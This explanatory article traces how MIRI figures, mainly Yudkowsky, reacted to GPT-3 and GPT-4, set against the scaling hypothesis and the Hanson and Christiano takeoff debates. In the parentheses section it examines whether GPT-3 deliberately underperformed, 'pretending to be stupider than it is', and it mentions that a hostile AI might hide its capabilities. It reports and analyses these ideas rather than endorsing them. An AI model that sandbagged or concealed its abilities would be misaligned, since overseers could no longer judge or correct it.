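# What MIRI's leaders said when GPT-3 and GPT-4 surprised them

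## The speakers, the two models and the dispute about takeoff speed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. It studies alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, especially once the system is smarter than they are. Its leaders argue that nobody yet knows how to do this, and that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Between 2020 and 2023, several of them said publicly that OpenAI's language models (programs that predict text) GPT-3 and GPT-4 could do more than they had expected, or could do it sooner.

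Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, worked there as a Senior Research Fellow and sat on its board. In October 2023 MIRI announced that he had become the board's chair, explaining that his views already carried a lot of weight in its strategy. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, became Executive Director in 2015 (Krakovna, *MIRI’s New Executive Director*, 2015). In 2023 he became President and Malo Bourgon replaced him as head of the organisation, on a trial basis from February and officially from June. Bourgon had been chief operating officer since his promotion to second-in-command (MIRI, 2016). Rob Bensinger has worked in communications at the institute since 2013, according to MIRI's staff page *Rob Bensinger*, and explains its research and strategy to outsiders.

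### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple, connected arithmetic units whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text. To write, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

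In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, explains why a task as dull as predicting text might produce something like intelligence. Branwen measures the model's error in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common reduces it to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2, the sentences start to make sense. People doing the same task reach roughly 0.7.

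The last improvements are the hardest to make. A model that writes "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things" has only one letter wrong, and learning to match pronouns to names lowers its average loss by less than 0.02 bits. Branwen argues that to remove the remaining errors, the model must keep track of who is alive, what freezers do to ice cream and how the parts of an argument fit together.

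He admits that this argument had never convinced him on its own. Until GPT-3 changed his mind, he thought there might not be enough of the necessary text, or that a network might keep learning surface facts without ever learning the reasoning.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that uses its whole network for every token. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. The method was otherwise much the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairly straightforward increase in the size of the model, the amount of text and the length of training.

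To test a trained model on a particular task, researchers usually trained it again on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead left the parameters unchanged and put the task into the prompt, the text that the user types. A prompt might hold a few English sentences, each with its French translation, and then one more English sentence, which the model would translate by predicting what comes next. They tried this with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with one example ("one-shot") and with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model had to answer from memory, it scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score equalled or beat the best results from models that other researchers had trained specially for the test.

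GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words, and use an invented word after seeing it defined once. It did poorly at judging whether one statement follows from another and on some reading comprehension tests. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that examples in the prompt tended to help the larger models more. Nobody had designed this ability to pick up a task from the prompt. It appeared as the models grew, and Branwen found it the most surprising part of GPT-3.

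GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, followed in March 2023. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power for reasons of competition and safety, but it published exam results. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile of human candidates and the earlier GPT-3.5 at about the 10th. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4 scored at about the 88th percentile and GPT-3.5 at about the 40th. The gains were uneven. Both models rated below the 5th percentile in competitive programming, and on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school pupils, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, down from GPT-3.5's 36.

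OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text, then trained it further on human feedback. Its ability on exams seems to have come mostly from the first stage, since the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions without the second.

One further result bears directly on the question of surprise. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final prediction error, its loss, shortly after training began. It did so by fitting a curve to small models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power:

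L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power spent on training, a and b are constants fitted to the small models, and c is the error that no amount of computing power removes. The forecast was accurate. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. But it warned that other abilities remain hard to predict. For instance, larger models had been doing steadily worse on a test called "hindsight neglect", and GPT-4 reversed the trend. So a forecaster could have predicted the loss curve exactly and still been surprised by what GPT-4 could do.

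### The scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 strengthened the case for the strong scaling hypothesis, an old and unpopular idea. Branwen describes it as the claim that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, "we can simply train ever larger NNs" (neural networks) and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. On this view, general intelligence mainly requires size, data and computing power, with few or no further ideas needed.

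Branwen's explanation is roughly that a large network contains a vast number of partial solutions that compete to predict the data. Memorising is easy and wins early, because a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But it can't store every sum on the internet. With enough data, memorising takes more space than the general method, and the most efficient way to predict the answers is to calculate them. He supposes that the same pressure, over many kinds of problem, produces general methods for learning new tasks, and that GPT-2 was too small, or had trained too briefly, to develop them.

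He contrasts this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to the AI lab DeepMind. On that view, researchers must find the right algorithms piece by piece, much as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. Each piece may improve with size, but somebody has to invent it first. Progress would then depend on new ideas, rather than mostly on money and computers as it would if the strong version is true.

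Branwen had expected the returns to size to be falling off by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 showed that they weren't. That is good evidence that the curve went further than most people thought, but much weaker evidence that it goes all the way to general intelligence. Branwen extended the curve to a hypothetical GPT-4, with up to a thousand times the computing power, and could say what its loss would be. He said he didn't know what such a model would be able to do, and that as far as he knew nobody else did. The real GPT-4 is hard to use as evidence because OpenAI kept the details secret, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from new ideas.

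### Fast and gradual takeoff

"Takeoff" is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about its speed with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, or "foom", mainly because an AI could improve itself. He compared this to compound interest. An investor who spends the interest on a bond gains a fixed sum each year, so wealth y grows linearly (y = mt), while one who reinvests it gets exponential growth (dy/dt = my). He thought human researchers, whose brains stay the same, were like the first investor, and an AI that rewrites its own thinking would do at least as well as the second. He expected such self-improvement to either die out quickly or explode, because steady growth in between would need diminishing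 returns of exactly the right strength. He added that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, which "lightly suggests" that a few last changes can turn a limited mind into a general one. He also argued that a successful AI could spread to thousands of times more hardware in minutes.

Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he understood the coming technology better than almost anyone. Yet his team took over nothing, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community rather than one group. In Yudkowsky's summary, which he warned might be wrong, Hanson's idea applied to AI implies a population of specialised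 systems that trade skills and grow richer together, with none pulling ahead. Yudkowsky replied that human-like skill in one field needs most of a mind behind it, just as no economy could make toasters and nothing else. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives the timescale as hours to years for Yudkowsky and decades or longer for Hanson.

Ten years after that debate, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano restated the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). His main argument was that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first, and an AI only slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A doubling now takes about 25 years, so even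 this "slow" takeoff would mean extraordinary growth, about 19% a year over those four years. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Chimpanzees are a difficult case for Christiano's view, but he thinks the comparison is misleading. Evolution wasn't selecting them for science or technology, so large, easy improvements in those skills went unused until humans stumbled on them. He expects AI companies to pick up such improvements as they go, because they want useful systems at every step. Yudkowsky replied in 2021, in part, that the world might not notice a gradual rise in AI abilities, because regulators can keep a working self-driving car off the road and a hostile AI can hide what it can do. He also denied that small changes in design have small effects. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.999 more, but keeps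 growing if each leads to 1.001. Alexander's view was closer to Christiano's. He thought AI coding tools were already helping AI researchers a little, and that anyone who predicts a sudden jump after long, gradual progress should offer some positive evidence for it.

### Admissions and claims of vindication

The statements below include two kinds that are easy to confuse, admissions and claims of vindication. In an admission, the speaker says that a model did more, or did it sooner, than they had expected. Branwen, who was outside MIRI, made one in 2020. He had been highly sceptical of the people who put their faith in scale, and he wrote "I was wrong and they were right." In a claim of vindication, the speaker says that the same progress supports a theory they already held.

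Christiano had argued that before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it. In a reply that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky put the gap between mediocre and great at a month, or perhaps an hour "if reality is again more extreme along the Eliezer-Hanson axis than Eliezer". By writing "again", he conceded that he had misjudged things before, but only by not disagreeing with Hanson enough.

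Yudkowsky's surprise at GPT-3 matters more than most people's because his advice depends on his forecast of takeoff speed, and people make plans based on that forecast. If takeoff is fast, the whole theory of alignment has to be developed beforehand, without trial and error. If it is gradual, there will be time to test systems somewhat below human level and to involve governments.

The surprise may show only that Yudkowsky had the timing wrong. In that case, the danger he described is coming by the route he described, with fewer years left to prepare, and more alarm is warranted. Or his method may be at fault. In 2008 he thought that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, and he kept to "qualitative predictions" drawn from evolution and the logic of self-improvement. If that kind of reasoning failed to foresee what larger networks would do, it deserves less trust about later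 systems too, and it could either overstate or understate the danger.

The most damaging interpretation for Yudkowsky is that the theory itself is mistaken. Neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 became capable by rewriting itself; researchers made them larger and trained them for longer. Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that a fairly smooth rise to average human ability, driven by researchers, was possible but unlikely, and would count as "a hit against me to some degree". He did not expect such a system to keep improving smoothly past the level of a very smart human, and GPT-4 was not capable enough to test that prediction.

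## What Yudkowsky said about GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021

Branwen writes that GPT-3's release in May 2020 drew "remarkably little interest from researchers". That changed in July, when people outside OpenAI began posting examples of its output. Yudkowsky commented that month on two of them, one in which GPT-3 wrote an app and one in which it apparently failed to learn a lesson about parentheses.

### The app, and the claim against Hanson

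In the first example, a user gave GPT-3 a short description of an app, and GPT-3 apparently wrote working code for it. Yudkowsky, writing to Robin Hanson on Twitter, claimed "this case and trend as a substantial victory of my model" over Hanson's, because nobody had trained GPT-3 on that problem specifically. He then asked whether Hanson disputed "the direction of the update", meaning whose model the evidence favoured.

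The reasoning goes back to their debate of 2008. If AI consists of specialised systems that trade skills, as Hanson had expected, then writing apps is one such skill, and somebody has to build it. GPT-3 had trained only to predict text, and it could write an app anyway. (It didn't start from nothing, since the web pages it trained on contain a good deal of code.)

A commenter on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, made the argument at greater length. The commenter said that GPT-3's design contains nothing about apps, so its ability to write them must have come from general improvements, mostly in computing power. Further improvements of this kind could therefore bring a fairly abrupt change once a model becomes fully general. The commenter also warned that because GPT-3 is useful even though nobody has reliably aligned it, people might build far more powerful systems without reliably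 aligning those either.

The commenter's version also includes the sentence "We didn't expect this," which has no equivalent in Yudkowsky's tweet. Yudkowsky claimed vindication by naming a winner and a loser, but he didn't say what he had expected a language model to do by 2020.

By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson did not change his mind. In September 2021, in a long exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson "has still not gone 'Huh?'" at what had happened, although some of Hanson's readers had. He suggested that Hanson's ideas might be so abstract that they had never ruled out GPT-3.

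*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions in their published debate, quotes Hanson as writing that AI succeeds "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously", which is close to how OpenAI made GPT-3. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, though he allowed that some large agency might use huge amounts of hardware for its AI project from the start. According to the review, anyone who believed him would have been extremely surprised by the years from 2012 to 2020, when the computing power used for training doubled every six months and nearly always drove the gains.

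The two had also disagreed about whether AI projects could use each other's improvements. Yudkowsky thought their designs were too different for that. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as they do in most technologies, and they largely did, on the transformer, the kind of network GPT-3 uses. In the review, Yudkowsky comes out ahead on other points. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a database by hand, and had thought computer copies of human brains were slightly more likely to arrive before AI than after it. The review's overall conclusion is that Hanson probably did a little better, though the result could be anything from a draw to a clear win for him.

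The app fits Yudkowsky's side of the debate better than Hanson's, because one general system had picked up a skill that nobody set out to give it. But the tweet left out that the same model was also evidence for Hanson's views on hardware and shared designs.

### The lesson about parentheses

The second example came from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. A user named Arthur Breitman set up a lesson in which a teacher tried to show a character called John how to tell balanced parentheses, such as "( )", from unbalanced ones, such as "(", but John kept making mistakes.

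Yudkowsky wrote a Twitter thread about this, in which he considered two explanations. GPT-3 may have been unable to do the task. Or it may have recognised the pattern but written wrong answers anyway, because it predicts text and a reader who had seen John's earlier answers would predict that he would go on failing. In that case, this might be the first example "of an AI pretending to be stupider than it is". Yudkowsky was most scared that nobody could tell which explanation was right.

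Yudkowsky offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could either establish definitively whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" failed in that session or show that no prompt could get GPT-3 to learn parentheses of that difficulty. He expected the money to go unclaimed. He urged OpenAI to record inputs and random seeds so that it could reproduce any run exactly, and above all to find ways of seeing what goes on inside such systems.

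After another user posted the thread on LessWrong, readers ran their own tests. One tried AI Dungeon with characters who were supposed to be good at mathematics, then with an imaginary calculator and an imaginary Python program. None of these did well. When the reader had a mathematician character write examples of balanced parentheses, the program eventually produced endless opening ones. That looked much more like automatic completion than acting, and the reader called Yudkowsky's challenge "an outrageously one-sided demand for rigor". Another reader used a plain prompt with no characters and got correct answers to four short examples, so GPT-3 had at least some of the ability. A third counted John's answers and found 18 right out of 32, about what guessing would give. This reader also pointed out that Breitman had edited out mistakes GPT-3 made when writing the teacher's lines. If GPT-3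 made mistakes as the teacher too, John's character can't be the whole explanation.

Someone else proposed a cleaner experiment. GPT-3 can assign a probability to any given continuation, so a tester could put the same question to a clever character and to a stupid one and compare the results:

gap = P(right answer | clever character) − P(right answer | stupid character)

If GPT-3 does worse because of the character it is writing for, the gap will be large. Repeating the test with harder and harder questions would show where the ability runs out. These results would be useful but wouldn't quite answer Yudkowsky, because the gap would be large whether the network computed the right answer and didn't output it, or never computed it while writing for the stupid character. Telling these apart would require following the calculation inside the network, which one reader was 99% sure nobody could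 do.

Others didn't find this puzzling. They said that GPT-3 imitates text, so it naturally writes foolish things for a foolish character, and that "pretending" is the wrong word for this.

Nobody seems to have collected the money. The AI Alignment Forum's *Bounties & Prizes (active)* page still listed the offer five years later, but this is weak evidence because the people who post bounties are responsible for marking them as closed. What happened in Breitman's session remains unknown.

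Yudkowsky repeated this complaint in March 2021, when he and Evan Hubinger, both then at MIRI, commented on a draft proposal by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra proposed training models like GPT-3 to give the best health advice they could, using feedback from people who might know less about medicine than the models did. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-3 "has a great store of medical knowledge", but that nobody knew where in the network it was or how to make the model apply it. Users had to perform "elaborate dances" to turn each task into text for GPT-3 to continue. If AI was still that opaque when it became superhuman, he added, "we are all immediately dead". Hubinger agreed that research into how language models work internally was the most valuable kind of ordinary machine-learning research. MIRI later took up the same worry in its Visible Thoughts Project.

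In these comments, Yudkowsky accepted that training on only text prediction had given GPT-3 "a wide-ranging variety of inner knowledge" that could in principle help with many tasks. He didn't say whether he had expected less.

### Shallow and deep generality

Yudkowsky gave a fuller account of GPT-3 on 14 September 2021, while going through Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds passage by passage. He said that GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play board games and video games, both had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". In his view, neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee, but GPT-3 could handle many more problems than a chimpanzee could, as long as someone wrote them as ordinary text.

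His explanation starts from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Gradient descent can memorise shallow patterns far faster than evolution can write genes, and it can run on many computers at once, so it can process far more data than any animal meets in its life. The patterns overlap and combine, and the result is "a weird pseudo-intelligence" in every field where somebody can supply an enormous dataset, which doesn't carry over far beyond those fields.

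Humans have deep generality in Yudkowsky's sense. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, but the same brains could also build a nuclear plant, even though no ancestor had ever practised metallurgy or nuclear physics. GPT-3 covers a subject because text about it was in its training data, while people can come to understand subjects on which there is no data yet.

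Yudkowsky concluded from this that AI researchers might find a way to make a limited mind general before the shallow kind of AI had time to change the economy. He still believed, as he had in 2008, that a fairly small change could be enough. If he is right, GPT-3's wide range of skills is poor evidence about how near the deeper kind of AI is.

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* gives partial support for applying the description to GPT-3. The essay, written around that time by someone who doubted that larger versions of GPT-3 would be dangerous, argues that such models mostly interpolate, or fill in between examples they have already seen. A network trained on points from the curve y = x² will fit the curve well in the range the points cover but go wrong outside it, because it never finds the rule. Equations for basic physics were probably somewhere in GPT-3's training text, but the essay reports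 that it correctly answered only 35% of a set of multiple-choice questions on basic physics concepts, when guessing would give 25%.

The same essay describes an exception, however. Small transformers that trained for long enough on certain arithmetic operations jumped to 100% accuracy, which suggests they had found the rule. Researchers call this "grokking". The essay predicts that grokking will be rare, partly because a simple network failed to learn the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid puzzle, from over a million examples. Its frequency matters because Branwen's explanation of why size helps relies on the same switch from memorising to a general method. If that switch happens often, shallow learning can turn into something deeper without any new idea, and Yudkowsky's distinction becomes much weaker.

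### Few applications

A week later, on 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had few uses because it still got some things wrong and left others out. He compared it to a car that drives itself well in 99% of road situations, which is "economically almost worthless" because nobody can trust it with the remaining 1%. He added that such cars would be valuable in a new city where no other cars were allowed, but suggested that nobody could build new cities any more.

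Christiano agreed that GPT-3 wasn't much use, but he thought this was mainly because it was "still really dumb", and that the gaps mattered much less. The disagreement matters because a system held back by gaps may be worth little until somebody closes the last of them and then suddenly be worth a great deal, while a system held back by stupidity should become more valuable as it gets smarter.

They also differed over how large a step GPT-3 had been. Yudkowsky had already said that, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, "a whole bunch of stuff just seemed to simultaneously click". He now asked Christiano whether any measurement would capture the change in quality that so many people said they had felt. Christiano answered that OpenAI had spent about a hundred times more, and that he would rather talk about a particular application. The published results mostly support Christiano. *How I'm thinking about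 GPT-N* notes that scores rose smoothly with size on most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, but jumped on a few, including addition and subtraction.

### GPT-3 and a person at the 10th percentile

Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 with people in most detail that autumn, in a conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. The two were trying to work out how good AI could become at science before it was generally intelligent.

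Ngo expected AI to do research better than a "village idiot" before it reached general intelligence. He said that a village idiot nevertheless has whatever chimpanzees lack. He also argued that, since village idiots and Einsteins have such similar brains, it would be strange if the limit of AI without general intelligence fell in the narrow gap between them. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the limit was below the village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

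Yudkowsky also conceded that the distance from village idiot to Einstein was "a little broader as a target than I used to think", because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone. His evidence came from Go, though, and he still thought that machines were crossing such ranges faster and faster.

Because "village idiot" suggests someone with a damaged mind, Ngo offered to talk about a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence instead. Yudkowsky thought that was "super high" and far beyond GPT-3. Ngo was less sure. He agreed that GPT-3 was worse than such a person at common sense, but thought it might not be worse at talking about abstract science. He asked for something clear-cut that the person could do and GPT-3 couldn't. Yudkowsky suggested making sense at all, and then inventing a handaxe when nobody had ever seen one. When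 Ngo asked whether people at the 10th percentile really invent handaxes, Yudkowsky said that if they don't, GPT-3 certainly doesn't, which may well be true but would mean that inventing a handaxe doesn't distinguish them from GPT-3.

He conceded that GPT-3 had "a real breadth advantage" in some areas, since it had read so much more. But he said "the breadth doesn't add up because it lacks the depth" of even someone at the 10th percentile. He thought such a person, given good pay and a year with an editor, could learn to write sentences about economics that sounded more like an argument than GPT-3's did, and would still understand no economics.

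Ngo tried to turn this into an experiment. People would have an introductory economics textbook for a month, and then they and GPT-3 would be asked what inflation is and what happens to a price when supply goes up. Ngo asked what share of people would beat GPT-3. Yudkowsky typed a shrug, and when Ngo offered him 0.5%, 5% or 50%, he objected to the comparison because GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He thought a fairer test would have the person read something like a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation, write new ones, and get feedback on whether they sounded real. The one firm expectation he offered was that many people at the 10th percentile, if paid well enough, could learn to multiply six-digit numbers by hand, which GPT-3 could not do reliably.

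These opinions rested on Yudkowsky's view that producing fluent sentences about economics is about as relevant to scientific talent as a calculator's perfect arithmetic, "only less so". As evidence, he said that academia's "publication factories" already rearrange scientific sentences into plausible new papers, in enormous quantities and with more sophistication than GPT-3, but that very little real progress results. He believed that working scientists pass the actual skill on to one another through something like apprenticeship.

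Ngo asked about a future GPT-N that could hold a reasonable position in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new. He thought that if it had read them somewhere, it could win such debates and still have "no ability to do science", make the first handaxe or design nanotechnology. Ngo said this position was coherent but hard to test. Even AI-written papers that passed peer review wouldn't count against it, because Yudkowsky put so little trust in peer review.

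Ngo was right about that, because Yudkowsky's claim covers only systems that remix what they have read. If a later language model makes a real discovery, Yudkowsky can say that it is no longer merely remixing, and the discovery won't count against his claim. Two other remarks he made in the same conversation were at more risk of being proved wrong. He suspected that AI without much general intelligence would not reach the level of the village idiot. He also said it would be "quite weird" if there were a long period when AIs could converse like humans and run their own corporations but were still not much good at science.

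### What he conceded

In July 2020 Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as a win for his views, without qualification. In the autumn of 2021 he conceded some points, usually because Ngo or Christiano had pressed him.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky how strongly GPT-3's abilities supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky answered that they were "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which seemed to him close to Christiano's. He meant Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as evidence because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction" about it. He added that this was not enough to convince him that a vastly larger GPT would match human performance, and that he had his own ideas about how to reach general intelligence, which were not "just scaling up Stack More Layers".

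Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent. "[N]ot especially that come to mind?" Yudkowsky replied. He added that his view of the future didn't imply that he should know such things, "unless there is a rare flash of predictability".

If Yudkowsky never predicted what AI would do on the way to general intelligence, GPT-3 can't have proved him wrong about it. But then it is hard to see how GPT-3 could have been a "substantial victory" for his model, except in the limited sense that Hanson's model fitted it worse. Christiano had made the same complaint in September, saying that if the two views didn't lead to different predictions in advance, Yudkowsky shouldn't "claim credit for the worldview making great predictions". Christiano's impression was that any predictions one could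 draw from Yudkowsky's views for 2015 to 2020 had been "much more wrong than right".

Yudkowsky's reply to that last remark was his clearest admission of error in the September exchange. He said that those years had turned out "much more Eliezerish" than he was himself, on the scale from him to Hanson, "which sure is a case of me being wrong". Earlier the same evening he had counted the same events in his favor, listing Hansonian expectations that he thought "now stand refuted", including the expectation that nothing as general as GPT-3 would appear.

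Four days later, Yudkowsky cited the error in follow-up comments with Bensinger and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, while explaining to Tallinn how capable an AI would have to be before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. He was sure only that a level well above the mathematician John von Neumann would be enough. But deep learning in the 2010s had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson, and he thought reality might again be more extreme than his safe estimate. The process might even start from an AI that was "in some sense dumber than human".

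On 19 October, in his continuing discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky posted that something had struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". The published comment contains only that line and a link to a tweet from @tamaybes, and it doesn't mention GPT-3. The tweet evidently contained a graph, because on 4 November Yudkowsky referred to "the graph I posted earlier" as possibly favouring Christiano.

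By then he was taking back most of the iota. The day before, he had brought up EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, and said that, if the report was true, it looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. Christiano thought a fourfold improvement in a year was not very strange on a test that few people had worked on. Yudkowsky answered that if EfficientZero shouldn't change people's minds much, then neither should most of the graph.

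His plainest admission came in another discussion, published that November. He said it had been "very unpleasantly surprising to me how little architectural complexity is required" to get systems that generalise, and how fast they improve with more computing power. He also accepted that, as a consequence, AI might stay around human level for a while before any explosive self-improvement began, which went against his 2008 position. This fits GPT-3 very well, but he didn't name the model or say which of its abilities he had failed to expect, and he again presented the surprise as a case of reality being further from Hanson's position than his own was. None of his statements from these two years is as direct about a particular model as his 2023 statements about GPT-4.

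## What Yudkowsky said about GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Yudkowsky gave several long interviews in the weeks before and after. His hosts weren't alignment specialists, and they asked simple questions, such as how clever the new model was and whether it had changed his mind.

### February, before GPT-4

In February he appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had recently drawn about 100 million users, and Adams began by asking how worried people should be about it. Yudkowsky answered "Zero", because "It's not smart enough to do anything really wrong" (*Full Transcript*).

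Yudkowsky doubted that some further prompt would reveal a far more capable system in ChatGPT, because people kept finding prompts that made it sound smarter but each one improved it only slightly. The program also sometimes failed to predict what a person would say next. Since its training had rewarded that kind of prediction, he concluded that it probably lacked the ability. In 2020, when GPT-3 failed the lesson about parentheses, he had been much less willing to treat a failure as a sign of inability.

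Adams then asked whether ChatGPT was a big step forward. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had been the big step and that ChatGPT was a commercial version of it. He knew GPT-4 only from rumours. He hoped that the technology would stall with this generation or the next because it was too unreliable for any job that has to go right 99.999% of the time. He hoped that ten quiet years would follow, but added, "This is not what I actually predict." He expected investors to waste most of their money, but said that 1% of $10 billion could still pay for something that worked.

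Yudkowsky later explained why he thought a superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people. He allowed that strange things might happen first. "I did not see ChatGPT coming," he admitted. He also hadn't foreseen Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, or "AIs smoking humans in rap battles before the end of the world". He noted that these systems were clearly much dumber than people.

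Yudkowsky was admitting that he had misjudged which skills AI would develop early. But when Adams asked what goals an AI might have, Yudkowsky used GPT-3 as an example and said in passing that he didn't think "this line of technology" would end the world, "but maybe it does, in like GPT-7".

Yudkowsky also told Bankless that ChatGPT was less general than a human, but that it was "genuinely ambiguous" whether it was more or less general than a chimpanzee. This is hard to reconcile with his 2021 statement that GPT-3 was not as deeply general as a chimpanzee, though it could handle many more problems. He may have been thinking only of breadth in 2023, and he didn't present the answer as a change of mind.

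### What he told Lex Fridman

The Lex Fridman Podcast released an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on 30 March, sixteen days after GPT-4 came out. Yudkowsky told Fridman that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm was going to take us". He said he had been wrong "about how far neural networks would go", and that Gwern Branwen had been more right.

This goes well beyond what he had said in February. He was surprised then that ChatGPT and the rap battles had arrived before the end of the world, but he could still think of them as clever products of a method that wouldn't get much further. Now he was saying that he had underestimated how far the method could go.

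Fridman then asked whether general intelligence can be measured, and whether Yudkowsky would know it when he saw it. Yudkowsky said that if the change is gradual enough, borderline cases are always hard to judge. Some people saw a spark of general intelligence in GPT-4, while others thought general intelligence was fifty years away, which he said they couldn't possibly know even if it was true.

Fridman then asked whether there might be a sudden shift, after which nobody could doubt that a machine was generally intelligent. "I was expecting more of that," Yudkowsky said. He had pictured engineers stacking up a series of discoveries like the transformer, until a final one produced something that was "more clearly general intelligence". Instead, he supposed, OpenAI had taken more or less the same design as GPT-3 and used perhaps 20 times as much computing power. He described the result as "kind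 of on the threshold and neither here nor there". The figure of 20 was his own guess, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design or how much computing power it used.

Yudkowsky had expected one last invention to mark the point where general intelligence began. Instead, he saw a larger version of a familiar program, which some people called general and others didn't. This mistake was separate from misjudging how far neural networks would go, because a person could have guessed correctly how capable GPT-4 would be and still have expected such an invention.

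Yudkowsky immediately tried to avoid being wrong "in the same way that I've been wrong before" by suggesting that GPT-5 might be more clearly a general intelligence, and that turning back would be harder once companies had built such a system into the economy.

### How far scaling went

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also interviewed Yudkowsky, at about the time Fridman's interview came out. They recorded it the day after *Time* magazine published an article by Yudkowsky calling for a halt to large AI training runs. Patel released the four-hour interview, *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), on 6 April. He says he spent it trying to come up with reasons why AI might not kill everyone.

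In one of his early questions about the article, Patel asked why anyone should demand a halt now, when the systems weren't yet dangerous, rather than wait for GPT-6. Yudkowsky replied that it had been "very hard to call the rate" at which these systems gained abilities as they grew. GPT-4 had gone "a bit beyond in some ways" the point he had thought the method would reach, so he didn't know what GPT-5 would be like. He thought it more likely than not that GPT-5 wouldn't end the world, but by then earlier models might be so widely used that a halt would be harder to arrange. He used his own poor forecast as a reason to stop early, since people might not be able to tell which model would be dangerous.

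About half an hour later, Patel asked whether large language models could lead to artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky began his answer with "I don't know." He had previously thought that "stack more layers" wouldn't produce general intelligence. The phrase is his shorthand for making a transformer more capable mainly by making it bigger, since a transformer consists of many layers of the same basic design (GPT-3 has 96). He had used the phrase in the 2021 conversation with Ngo that Bensinger and colleagues published.

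Yudkowsky said GPT-4 had "gotten further than I expected stacking more layers of transformers to get". He acknowledged that OpenAI might have done something besides adding layers, since it had kept the design secret, which he thought was correct. But he said the model had gone further than he expected regardless of how OpenAI had built it, and he was "no longer willing to say that GPT-6 does not end the world".

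Yudkowsky's position had changed less since February than it sounds. He had already told Bankless then that GPT-7 might do it. In March he stopped presuming that it wouldn't, but he didn't go so far as to presume that it would. Later in the interview he said that GPT-4 might be as far as the method went. He knew of no rule against that, though he wouldn't have bet on it.

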